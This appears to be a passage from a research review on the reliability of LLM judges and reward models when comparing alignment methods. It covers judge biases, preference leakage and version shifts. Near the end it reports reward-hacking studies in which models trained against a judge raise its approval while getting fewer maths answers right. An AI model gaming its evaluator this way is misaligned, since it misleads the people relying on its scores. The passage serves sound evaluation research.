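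The rough check assumes a loading of 1. If the loading might differ from 1, the natural solution is to regress the judge's scores on the human scores and the method, but noise in the human scores biases the estimates. Suppose A is truly better by 0.4, the judge is perfect, and the human scores have a reliability of 0.7 within each method. The estimated loading is then 0.7 instead of 1, which accounts for only 0.28 of A's lead. The remaining 0.12 wrongly appears as judge bias in A's favor.

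Sunkavalli ran into the same problem with Brazilian exam essays, where judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human marks on average and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. Either a low loading or noisy human marks could produce this pattern. Sunkavalli therefore used a collection of English essays marked by two human raters, grouped the essays by one rater's marks and compared the judges' scores with the other rater's marks. The compression of the judges' scores toward the middle remained in two of the four essay sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the last. Researchers checking for a method bonus can split their human ratings in the same way, or use a model that allows for error in those ratings.

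### When invariance is only partial

Often invariance fails for only some criteria. The researcher can then let the intercepts of those criteria differ between groups and use the remaining criteria to link the groups, provided at least two are invariant. The gap between methods is worth reporting both with and without the failing criteria. Dropping a criterion altogether is riskier. If people care about clarity, excluding it because a judge scores it oddly leaves out part of what makes an answer good.

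If the anchors provide an estimate of the bonus, the researcher can subtract it. In the example, subtracting 0.3 from B's scores changes the gap from −0.1 back to +0.2, and dividing by the loading of 0.5 recovers the human gap of 0.4. But any error in the estimate carries over into the corrected gap. If the estimate has a standard error of 0.1, the corrected gap of 0.2 has a margin of error of at least 0.2, so A's lead is barely distinguishable from zero.

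If most criteria fail, there is no common scale, and the paper should report each type of evaluator separately.

### Reward models and binary verdicts

Most reward models give one number per output, and a factor model can't be fitted to a single score because a low loading and a large error have the same effect. Scoring the output again doesn't help, since a reward model normally returns the same number. Researchers can still estimate the loading and any method-specific shift by comparing the rewards with human ratings of the anchors. Reward models that score several attributes separately allow the full test.

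Looking at pairs of outputs with equal rewards to see whether people prefer one method can be misleading. If method A is better on average and the reward model is noisy but unbiased, people will still tend to prefer A's output in these pairs.

Binary verdicts, such as safe or unsafe, have a single threshold and carry less information than ratings, so the test needs more outputs. Pairwise verdicts remove the judge's severity but leave its discrimination and any bonus it gives one method. *Who can we trust?* (2026) estimates each judge's reliability from its pairwise verdicts. On SummEval, less reliable judges contradicted themselves more often (correlation 0.90), for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Counting contradictions is therefore a simple check on discrimination, but it can't reveal a bonus, because a judge that always prefers one method can still be perfectly consistent.

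### A high correlation between different scales

Sachdeva and Boudol applied Rasch models to hate speech, which already had a scale based on human ratings. For that scale, 11,143 people had rated 50,070 social media comments on ten items, from general sentiment to whether the comment calls for genocide. Nine LLMs answered the same questions about up to 5,990 of the comments. A scale built from the LLMs' answers alone ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.916.

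Despite this, the LLMs used the questionnaire differently from the human raters. All nine were more likely than the median human to label comments as hateful. Their severity also varied by item, departing significantly from the model's general severity in 30 of the 90 combinations of model and item. All nine were especially likely to apply the overall label of hate speech but generally less likely to call a comment dehumanizing, violent or genocidal. For one comment about violence against disabled people, 75% of human raters but 11% of LLMs said it called for genocide.

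Some of the rating scales also did not work properly for the LLMs. "Strongly agree" should require a more hateful comment than "agree", but the estimated thresholds for dehumanization, violence and genocide were out of order. The LLMs still agreed well with one another about violence (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758), so good agreement doesn't show that the categories work. People had also struggled with some of these scales, and the creators of the human scale merged categories to fix them.

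The closest parallel to a method-specific bonus was differential functioning by target group. For example, all nine LLMs flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity would predict. The shift was statistically significant in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group, though with thousands of comments even small shifts can be significant.

People wrote these comments, so the study doesn't show how common such shifts are between alignment methods. It does show that a high correlation guarantees little. The correlation of 0.916 was much easier to achieve because the comments ranged from supportive to genocidal. Two checkpoints from the same base model differ far less than these comments do, and a small shift could reverse their order without noticeably lowering the correlation.

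### Checking the judge before comparing it with people

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the graded response model to check judges in two phases. The first phase introduces typos, line breaks or synonyms into the grading prompt. A judge passes if the spread of estimated quality within each score stays nearly constant across these versions, with a coefficient of variation below 10%, and if more than 70% of the variance in its quality estimates reflects real differences. If the judge passes, the second phase compares its quality estimates with those from human ratings.

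Many judges leave parts of the scale unused. A judge that gives only 3, 4 or 5 out of 5 has two thresholds instead of four, so its thresholds and discrimination aren't comparable with those of a judge that uses every score. Choi and colleagues instead compare the estimated qualities, partly by measuring the distance between the judge's distribution of quality and the human distribution. This distance can be small even if the judge and the humans rank the outputs differently, so a comparison of alignment methods still needs a test for method-specific shifts.

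People and LLMs may also find different outputs hard to judge. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate Rasch models to SummEval ratings from humans and from 17 open-weight LLM judges. They measured an output's difficulty as the average distance between its actual ratings and those the Rasch model predicted. Between the expert raters and the seven largest judges, the rank correlation was 0.69 for quality but only 0.09 for difficulty.

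With only three experts, the difficulty estimates are noisy, which would lower the correlation even if both groups struggled with the same summaries. The differences between criteria are more convincing. In the full panels, 75% of factual-consistency ratings counted as hard for the LLMs and 51% for people, compared with 35% and 57% for coherence. LLM judges of this size would be least dependable for comparing alignment methods that differ mainly in factual accuracy.

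### When the judge is updated

A new version of an LLM judge is in effect a new evaluator. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested three judge updates using machine-learning research proposals and distinguished three kinds of change. A change of origin moves all scores up or down. In a change of order, the judge weighs criteria differently, so some proposals swap places in the ranking. In a loss of resolution, the judge can no longer tell proposals apart.

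| Update | Average change, in standard deviations | Rank correlation between versions | Share of top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (not significant) | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% |

Some of this turnover is noise, since rescoring the proposals with the same version also changed the ranking. The updates added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

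The most important changes don't show up in the averages. Mistral's new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific explanation for each. On code reviews, its scores still separated good work from bad. Gemma's new version scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher than the old version did, so no constant correction could convert the old scores into new ones. This change may well have been an improvement, because the new version separated sound proposals from flawed ones much better.

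If a judge update shifts every score by the same amount, the shift cancels, like any difference in severity, as long as one version scored both alignment methods. An update that changes how the judge orders responses can alter the winner even when one version scored both. Researchers should therefore rescore older baselines when they update the judge, and check whether the ranking of methods has changed.

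Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls on anchor proposals before adopting a new judge version. They recommend rejecting the new version if its scores have collapsed, rescoring everything if the ranking has changed more than it does on repeated scoring, and recalibrating if only the average has moved. They chose the thresholds after seeing some of the data, but applied them unchanged to two other updates. For the update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the anchor scores correctly showed that the judge had become stricter but underestimated the change, at 0.45 standard deviations compared with 0.73 on the full pool.

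Detecting a simple change in severity takes less data. Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of five version changes reliably, while the smallest change needed about 100.

### Reliable judges that miss what matters

A judge can be consistent without measuring quality well. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that an LLM judge's repeated ratings on SummEval agreed with each other more than different people's ratings did. But the LLM judges' agreement with experts was at most 0.726, for factual consistency, and was sometimes negative for fluency. Experts are an imperfect standard too, since their agreement with one another on relevance was only 0.398.

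Anand's SummEval result is weak evidence that the judges and experts were measuring different things. Adding judges and articles raised Eρ² much more than it raised agreement with experts, but the two measures are on different scales. A rough calculation from Anand's variance components shows that if judges and experts measured exactly the same quality, the expected rank correlations would be about 0.59 for the smallest design and 0.76 for the largest. The observed values were close to these, at 0.60 and 0.71. The panel's failure to identify the experts' top three systems is more worrying, because a good overall correlation can come mostly from recognizing the bad systems.

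A more direct test of validity is to change an output and see whether the judge responds correctly. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, made small edits to scientific claims. Some made a claim go further than its evidence supported, for example by removing "may" or extending a result from one river basin to all basins. Others changed only the format, register or word order. Three people decided which edits changed what was claimed, so the test did not depend on another model's labels.

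Seven judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught 56.1% of the edits that mattered. All seven noticed more often when a claim was broadened to cover more cases (38.3% on average) than when it was stated more confidently (26.2%). They caught the removal of a hedge only 21.0% of the time.

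The gap is partly due to the choice of threshold. Chen and colleagues required each judge to ignore at least 90% of the harmless edits, and a looser requirement would let judges catch more of the important ones. Most of the judges were also small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better. Still, the result suggests that judges like these may fail to penalize a training method that makes a model overconfident, even if their scores are consistent.

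Agreement with human votes does not guarantee that a judge is assessing the content. Chen and colleagues also trained a simple predictor on surface features such as length and punctuation, and it matched 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench, where guessing would match 50%. A judge could therefore reach much of its agreement with people through such features alone.

Researchers could apply the edit test to each alignment method separately by inserting the same kinds of error into outputs from A and B. If the judge lowers its scores less for errors in B's outputs, the judge's loading differs between the methods, and B's average score will be too high whenever B's outputs contain such errors.

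## Judge biases that favour one method's outputs

A judge biased towards method B is usually responding to a feature of B's answers, such as their length or tone. Such a feature makes B's measured gain vary between evaluators only if the two methods' answers differ in it and the evaluators weight it differently. Suppose one judge adds 3 win-rate points for every 100 extra words and another adds 1. If B's answers are 150 words longer than A's, the judges' estimates of B's lead will differ by (3 − 1) × 1.5 = 3 points.

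Judges that give length the same weight can still all be wrong. If every judge adds 3 points per 100 words and one method's outputs are 150 words longer, the judges will agree on a lead that includes 4.5 points for length. Only a comparison with human judgments can show whether this is a bias, since people may value the extra words too.

Judges' weights have changed over time. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran twelve bias tests on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, taking nine of the tests from an earlier benchmark called CALM. Most tests change one feature in a pair of answers and count how many verdicts change. The researchers also submitted each original pair twice, so that they could subtract the changes that happen by chance. The table gives the verdicts changed per 100, beyond chance:

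| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order | 37 | 21 | 1–6 |
| Padding the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0–3 |
| Padding the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10–19 |
| Giving either answer an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29–38 |
| Adding a fake citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26–35 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo chose padded answers more often than the unpadded originals, while all five newer judges chose the originals more often. The older judge would therefore favour a method that produces wordy answers, and the newer ones would penalise it.

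Small gains are probably the most vulnerable to such biases. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing a reply. In most of the tests, 30% of verdicts changed when the model had originally given its choice a probability below 0.6, compared with 3% when it was above 0.9. Comparing two checkpoints from the same base model should produce many such close calls. The typed models and the newer LLM judges also tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, so a panel that mixes them may not average out the errors.

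### Length

Alignment methods often change how much a model writes, partly because reward models learn to favour long answers. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between a standard reward model's scores and answer length, even though its training data contained no explicit preference for length. A method that maximises such scores can raise them just by making the model write more.

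Evaluators also weight length differently. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most judges preferred longer answers but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), every reward model had a length bias, though not always in the same direction. Some developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for long answers but overcorrected, so their models preferred concise wrong answers to correct ones.

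Anand found that length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems on the three public prompt sets. Among answers to the same prompt, length and score correlated at 0.21 to 0.25. Some of this association may reflect useful content, since a better system may include more of it.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports a much smaller effect. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict on MT-Bench was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This is surprisingly low, because the judges matched about 80–85% of human votes, and surface features such as length predict those votes fairly well. The paper limits the finding to a single pairwise rubric, so it is weak evidence that length no longer matters.

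### The length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval's length correction, which Dubois and colleagues developed, uses this logistic regression:

log-odds of a win = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh((L_m − L_b) / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

The first term compares the tested model m with the baseline b. In the second, L is the length of an answer, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ is the judge's weight on length for this pair of models. The tanh function levels off, so a very long answer gains little more than a long one. The third term accounts for the difficulty of each instruction x. The researchers calculate the length-controlled win rate by setting the second term to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities over all 805 prompts.

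Suppose method B's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, φ is 0.5, and the other terms add up to −0.1. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, length adds 0.38 to the log-odds. The total is 0.28, which corresponds to a 57% chance of winning. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.1 and B's chance of winning is 47.5%, so B narrowly loses to the baseline.

Corrections of this size can reverse real comparisons. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard, a Mistral model trained with KTO had a raw win rate of 33.2%, compared with 15.8% for an older version of GPT-4, but the KTO model's answers were more than twice as long. After the correction, the win rates were 29.7% for the KTO model and 30.2% for GPT-4.

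Controlling for length raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for this was only suggestive (p = 0.07). It also made the benchmark harder to manipulate. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for more or less detail, which had changed its raw win rate so widely, moved its corrected rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing the length instructions could still move one DPO-trained model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%.

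Developers could also exploit the correction by cutting a model's bad answers to a few characters, because the regression would attribute the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 answers and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They then added a penalty that keeps the length coefficient φ small unless the data strongly support a larger value, which reduced the manipulated win rate to 12.2%.

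A simpler approach is to compare only answers of nearly equal length. *reWordBench* (2025) did this as a check, keeping pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens. That left only 100 to 250 pairs per setting. These pairs may also be unrepresentative, particularly if one method's answers are usually much longer than the other's.

### When length is part of quality

The main objection to length correction is that longer answers can be better. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which itself proposes a correction, states that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. People also distinguish length from wordiness more than LLM judges do. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), verbosity ratings had a correlation with raw length of 0.44 for humans and 0.87 for LLM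 judges. A correction could therefore penalise a method for giving fuller explanations.

A length-controlled win rate estimates only which model would win if both wrote equally long answers. AlpacaEval's creators originally did not correct for length because people in their data had shown a similar preference for longer answers. Dubois and colleagues added the correction after developers began exploiting the judge's preference in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

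This is a good reason to use the corrected figure as a check on the raw one, but not as a replacement for it. The regression can't separate padding from useful detail. If a model writes more on prompts where its answers contain more useful content, φ will include some of that content's value.

Better prompts can avoid much of the length bias. Anand's screened prompts often specified a length or format, and the correlation between length and score on them was almost zero (−0.004). When a prompt specifies a length, keeping to it is part of the answer's quality. To test a particular judge, researchers can pad some of each method's answers without adding information. If the judge scores the padded versions higher, it is rewarding length itself.

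### Style

The best-known evidence on style comes from Feuer and colleagues in 2024. The near-perfect match between style and overall ratings mentioned earlier was an average correlation of 0.999 across models, compared with 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. The researchers then altered the answers of their highest-scoring model. One important factual error in each answer cut the model's Arena-Hard score by 13%, and a sarcastic tone cut it by 96%. Sarcasm was the larger change, though, because it affected the whole answer rather than a single statement.

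Judged preference also correlated only weakly with scores on tests with known answers. Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores had a correlation of 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two large collections of such tests. Human preferences, as measured by Chatbot Arena, matched these tests more closely but still imperfectly, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.68. Part of the mismatch therefore comes from what people like, and a judge that imitated them perfectly would reproduce that part.

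Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench to measure what such judges miss. It combines 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, all with known answers. They used it to compare models before and after DPO:

| SFT dataset | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
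| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

DPO more than doubled the first model's Arena-Hard score while slightly reducing its world knowledge. An evaluator that gave most weight to world knowledge could reasonably have preferred the model without DPO.

A follow-up, *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), gives reason to doubt that style alone determined the verdicts. It found that most of the judges' criteria had correlations above 0.93 with one another. A judge may form one general impression and base every score on it, so a near-perfect correlation for style doesn't show that style caused the impression. The altered answers are better evidence of style's effect, because the researchers changed the tone themselves.

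These judges are old, and newer ones handle some errors of substance well. Lukassen and colleagues tested answers that reached a correct conclusion through nonsensical reasoning. The judges from 2026 failed to react in 2–10 of 100 cases beyond chance, compared with 35 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, the nonsense was blatant. One answer to a maths problem invoked unicorn horns and a dragon's scale. The small overstatements in the edit test described earlier are harder to catch.

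Newer judges remain very sensitive to tone. They chose the better answer 55 to 77 percentage points less often when it was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. Rewriting the worse answer in the same way made little difference, because they had seldom chosen it anyway. Some of the drop may be justified, since both answers were correct and differed mainly in clarity and coherence, which an emotional rewrite can reduce. Only human ratings of the same rewrites could separate bias from a real loss of quality.

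To test whether a judge favours method B over method A because of its style, researchers can rewrite a sample of A's answers in B's style and a sample of B's in A's style, then have people check that the content is unchanged. If the judge now prefers A's answers in B's style, it is rewarding presentation. For claims about accuracy, tests with known answers work better than trying to make a judge ignore style.

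### Position

Researchers can remove most of the effect of answer order through study design, because the order isn't a property of either method. In Anand's pairwise data, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. This exceeds the median gain of 7.0 points in the 53 published win-rate comparisons Anand collected. Yet only 15.9% of the papers in Anand's audit controlled the order.

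Let q be a system's average win rate over the two orders, and b its advantage from going first. Its win rates are then

first: q + b/2

second: q − b/2

The mean is q for any b, so running every comparison in both orders removes the advantage even if it differs between systems. In Anand's data, b reached 25 points for one system.

If both methods always go first against the baseline, the average advantage from going first cancels, but the difference between their advantages adds (b_B − b_A)/2 to the measured gap. In Anand's data, b had a standard deviation of 7.3 points, so for two systems drawn independently, this error has a standard deviation of 7.3 × √2 / 2, or about 5.2 points.

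Randomising the order of the outputs, as AlpacaEval does, works nearly as well when there are many prompts. If one position has an 8.6-point advantage, a chance imbalance in the order across 500 prompts would typically move a win rate by only 0.2 points.

Balancing the order of the answers removes the average advantage of going first, but it can't recover the information that the judge ignored. Suppose a judge picks the first answer on 20% of prompts regardless of content. Each method wins half of those comparisons, so a lead of 10 points on the remaining prompts shrinks to 8 overall. The winner stays the same, but a judge without this bias would measure a larger lead, so part of the method-by-evaluator interaction remains.

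Position bias has shrunk in the best judges but persists in others. Norman and colleagues found that the first answer's share of wins differed from half by 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The last two were highly consistent when they judged the same pairs again, so repeating a judgment in the same order wouldn't have revealed the bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped. All eight typed decision models were biased too, changing 8 to 24 more verdicts per 100 than chance would explain, so researchers who adopt them to save money should still run both orders.

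### Self-preference

A judge shows self-preference if it favours its own answers over equally good ones from other models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes two proposed mechanisms. The judge may recognise its own writing, or it may favour any text it can easily predict. The second mechanism matters more when comparing alignment methods, because the judge seldom scores its own answers, but one method's outputs may be easier for it to predict. This can happen when the judge or a related model helped produce that method's training data, which is called preference leakage.

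Anand found that self-preference explained 0.8% to 4.8% of the system-by-judge variance, so it was a minor cause of disagreement in that study. However, a judge's own answers were a small part of the data, and a bias that strongly affects a few systems can explain little of the variance across all 42 systems.

Raw scores can exaggerate self-preference. When Dubois and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Mistral Large as the AlpacaEval judge, Mistral Large's own win rate rose from 32.7% to 45.5%. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's also rose, from 19.3% to 28.9%, so much of Mistral Large's increase may have come from a general difference in how the new judge treated the baseline. The ranking of the five models didn't change. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) emphasises that a strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better.

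Researchers have tried to solve the skill problem by looking only at cases where the judge's own answer is worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this introduces a different error. A judge that couldn't answer a question may also be unsure which answer is right, and will sometimes pick its own by chance. They therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model to the same question. Self-preference is the difference between the two results:

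P(judge chooses its own inferior answer) − P(judge chooses another model's inferior answer)

On a set of maths problems, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1%, which fell to 20.0 percentage points after subtracting the control. For Llama 3.2 3B, the figure fell from 30.6% to −5.1 points, leaving no sign of self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

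The remaining effect was larger for some of the bigger models. The reduction was also smaller for open-ended tasks, such as following instructions, than for maths and code. Alignment papers rely on judges most often for open-ended tasks, but the evidence is weakest there because Roytburg and colleagues used other LLMs to decide which answers were inferior.

The simplest precaution when comparing two methods is to choose judges from model families that supplied neither the base model nor the training data. If that is impossible, researchers can have related and unrelated judges score the same outputs, then compare B's lead in the two groups. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses a similar crossed design to study preferences between model families, with no judge scoring its own outputs. Each group needs several judges, because one related judge could differ from one unrelated judge for many other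 reasons.

### How much of the disagreement does a feature explain?

To estimate how much a feature contributes, researchers can add it to the variance model as a covariate, refit the model and see how far the method-by-evaluator variance falls. The covariate must have a separate slope for each evaluator. A single shared slope describes only what all evaluators have in common, so it can't explain why they disagree. In the lme4 model given earlier, the additional terms for length are:

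```
+ length + (0 + length|evaluator)
```

With only two methods, a simpler version is to run one regression per evaluator. The outcome is B's score minus A's on each prompt, and the predictor is the difference in length. The slope is the evaluator's weight on length, and the intercept estimates B's lead at equal length. Suppose B's answers average 100 words more than A's and the results, in win-rate points, are:

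| Evaluator | B's raw lead | Weight per 100 words | B's lead at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| LLM judge | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Reward model | 10 | 6 | 4 |

The variance of the leads falls from 16 to 4, so length accounts for three quarters of the disagreement about the two methods. It also accounts for 4 of the 6 points of B's average lead. These fractions are very uncertain with only three evaluators, so they need bootstrap intervals. The real cause could also be a feature that tends to accompany length, such as bulleted lists.

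*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) applies a similar idea to the gap between human raters and LLM judges. Length significantly predicted the gap on both its datasets. People also rewarded creative and engaging answers more than the judges did, so a model that includes only length may leave much of the disagreement unexplained.

Researchers shouldn't adjust for a feature that the method was meant to improve. R-DPO, for instance, discourages long answers. If people prefer its answers because they are concise, controlling for length removes part of its success. Similarly, a method that teaches a model to show its working in maths will produce longer answers, and a comparison at equal length would penalise the method for an intended effect. In such cases, the raw lead measures the method's benefit, and the difference between the raw and adjusted leads shows how much of that benefit came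 through length.

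## Evaluators that share preferences with the training signal

A judge can favour one method's answers because the method learned the judge's taste during training. This usually happens in one of three ways:

- The judge, or a close relative of it, wrote the answers that the method learned from.
- The judge labelled the preference pairs, so it decided which answers the method would learn to prefer.
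- The reward model that scores the outputs also steered the training, or learned from the same preference data.

In each case, the method's score rises only with evaluators that share the preferences in its training signal, so the effect appears as a method-by-evaluator interaction. It distorts the comparison if only one method's training signal shares the evaluator's preferences, or if one method learns more of those preferences than the other.

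### Measuring preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured the first kind of overlap using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as both authors and judges. Each model answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of a base model (Mistral 7B or Qwen 2.5 14B) on each set of answers to create a "student" of each author. The judges compared the students in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

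If WR(i, j) is the win rate that judge j gives to model i's student, the preference leakage score is

score(i, j) = ½ × { [WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)] / AVG(i, j) + [WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)] / AVG(j, i) }

AVG(i, j) = [WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)] / 2

Each fraction shows how far a judge's verdict on its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' verdicts. On AlpacaEval 2, the Mistral students had these win rates against each other:

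| Judge | GPT-4o's student | Gemini's student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

GPT-4o's student averages 45.95%, and GPT-4o's own evaluation of it is 9.15 points higher, or 19.9% of the average. Gemini's student averages 54.05%, and Gemini's own evaluation of it is also 9.15 points higher, or 16.9% of the average. The mean of these two relative differences is 18.4%.

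When two students are evenly matched, each judge raises its own student's win rate by roughly half the score, here about 9 points. The score itself is not in win-rate points.

This calculation splits the disagreement equally between the judges, but one of them could account for all of it. To find out, Li and colleagues had three people compare the students' answers to 100 of the questions. Gemini favored its students the most relative to the human votes, and Llama the least.

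Averaged over both benchmarks, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero with both, but both judges could still be biased. If they have similar preferences, each will overrate the other's students as much as its own, and the score can't detect bias that favors both equally.

The judges do not seem to recognise their students' answers, since they did about as well as guessing when asked to identify them. The answers do contain features that distinguish the students, because a small classifier trained to tell three students apart identified the right one for 82.4% of answers. In a later run, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic features cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Much of the leakage therefore seems to be an ordinary style bias that the student acquired from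 its training data.

### How close the relation has to be

Li and colleagues varied the relation between the author of the training data and the judge, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini families:

| Author of the training data | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
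| A model trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| A model from the judge's family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

The second and third rows are the most worrying. In these rows, the first students generated the training data for a second generation of students, and the judges' preference for models descended from their own was almost as strong as before. A researcher who generates data with a small open model may therefore be passing on the preferences of whichever model it was trained on.

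The low figure for different series is harder to interpret because the judges in that test, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were weaker as well as more distantly related. A judge that can barely tell two answers apart gives both students a win rate near 50%, which also lowers the score. Rewording the judging prompt raised the same-model score on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7%, so small differences in the table are weak evidence.

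When the researchers replaced part of the training set with answers from people or other models, the score fell roughly in line with the share that still came from the judge. They found no threshold below which leakage disappeared.

Shared base weights may be a poor predictor of shared preferences. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 70B with Hermes 3.1, which has the same base weights but different post-training. Their preferences among 15 outcomes correlated at only 0.05, while Llama's correlated at 0.60 with those of DeepSeek, which shares none of its weights. Choosing between outcomes is a different task from grading answers, but the result suggests that researchers should check a judge's post-training data as well as its base model.

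### Learning methods absorb different amounts of a judge's taste

For comparisons of alignment methods, the most important result in *Preference Leakage* is that the score depends heavily on how the student learned:

| Learning method | What the judge supplied | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Full answers to imitate | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
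| DPO | A choice between two sampled answers | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| In-context learning | Four example answers in the prompt, with no training | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

A biased judge can therefore distort the ranking of two methods even if it helped train both. Halving the scores, as before, gives the SFT student a bonus of about 12 win-rate points and the DPO student a bonus of about 3. If similar bonuses applied against a fixed baseline, SFT would lead an equally good DPO model by about 9 points. That is more than SimPO's lead over DPO with Mistral-7B on either AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard.

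These figures do not isolate the algorithms. The SFT students copied the judge's text word by word, whereas DPO received only its verdicts on pairs of answers. The DPO models had also gone through SFT on human-written data first, which gave them a different style to start from. A fair test would cross the two factors:

| | Judge supplies text | Judge supplies labels only |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.6% | Imitate the sampled answers that the judge preferred: not tested |
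| DPO | Use the judge's own answers as the better ones: not tested |  5.2% |

If DPO on judge-written answers caused as much leakage as SFT did, the cause would be the text, and the choice of algorithm would hardly matter. Many preference datasets contain answers written by strong models, so the 5.2% figure is not a good reason for people who use them to assume that leakage is low.

DPO variants trained on identical pairs share the same link to the judge, so most of the resulting score advantage should cancel when they are compared. Some may remain, because a variant that moves further from its reference model could plausibly pick up more of the judge's preferences, though Li and colleagues did not compare DPO variants.

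### Training against a judge

The overlap is strongest when the judge supplies the reward during reinforcement learning. Training then reinforces whatever answers the judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Over-optimisation occurs when the judge's score keeps rising while quality, measured another way, stalls or falls.

The gap between a reward model's score and the true reward is known to grow with optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces this finding from early scaling laws to similar results for DPO. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the statistical reason. A reward model learns from one distribution of answers, but training moves the language model towards answers that were rare or absent in that distribution, so a reward model that is accurate on the original answers may not be accurate on the new ones.

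Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested this on school maths problems, where anyone can check the answer. The judges saw each solution but not the correct answer, and their verdicts were the only reward. These are the results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters after 150 training steps:

| Judge used in training | Answers the judge accepts | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
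| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |

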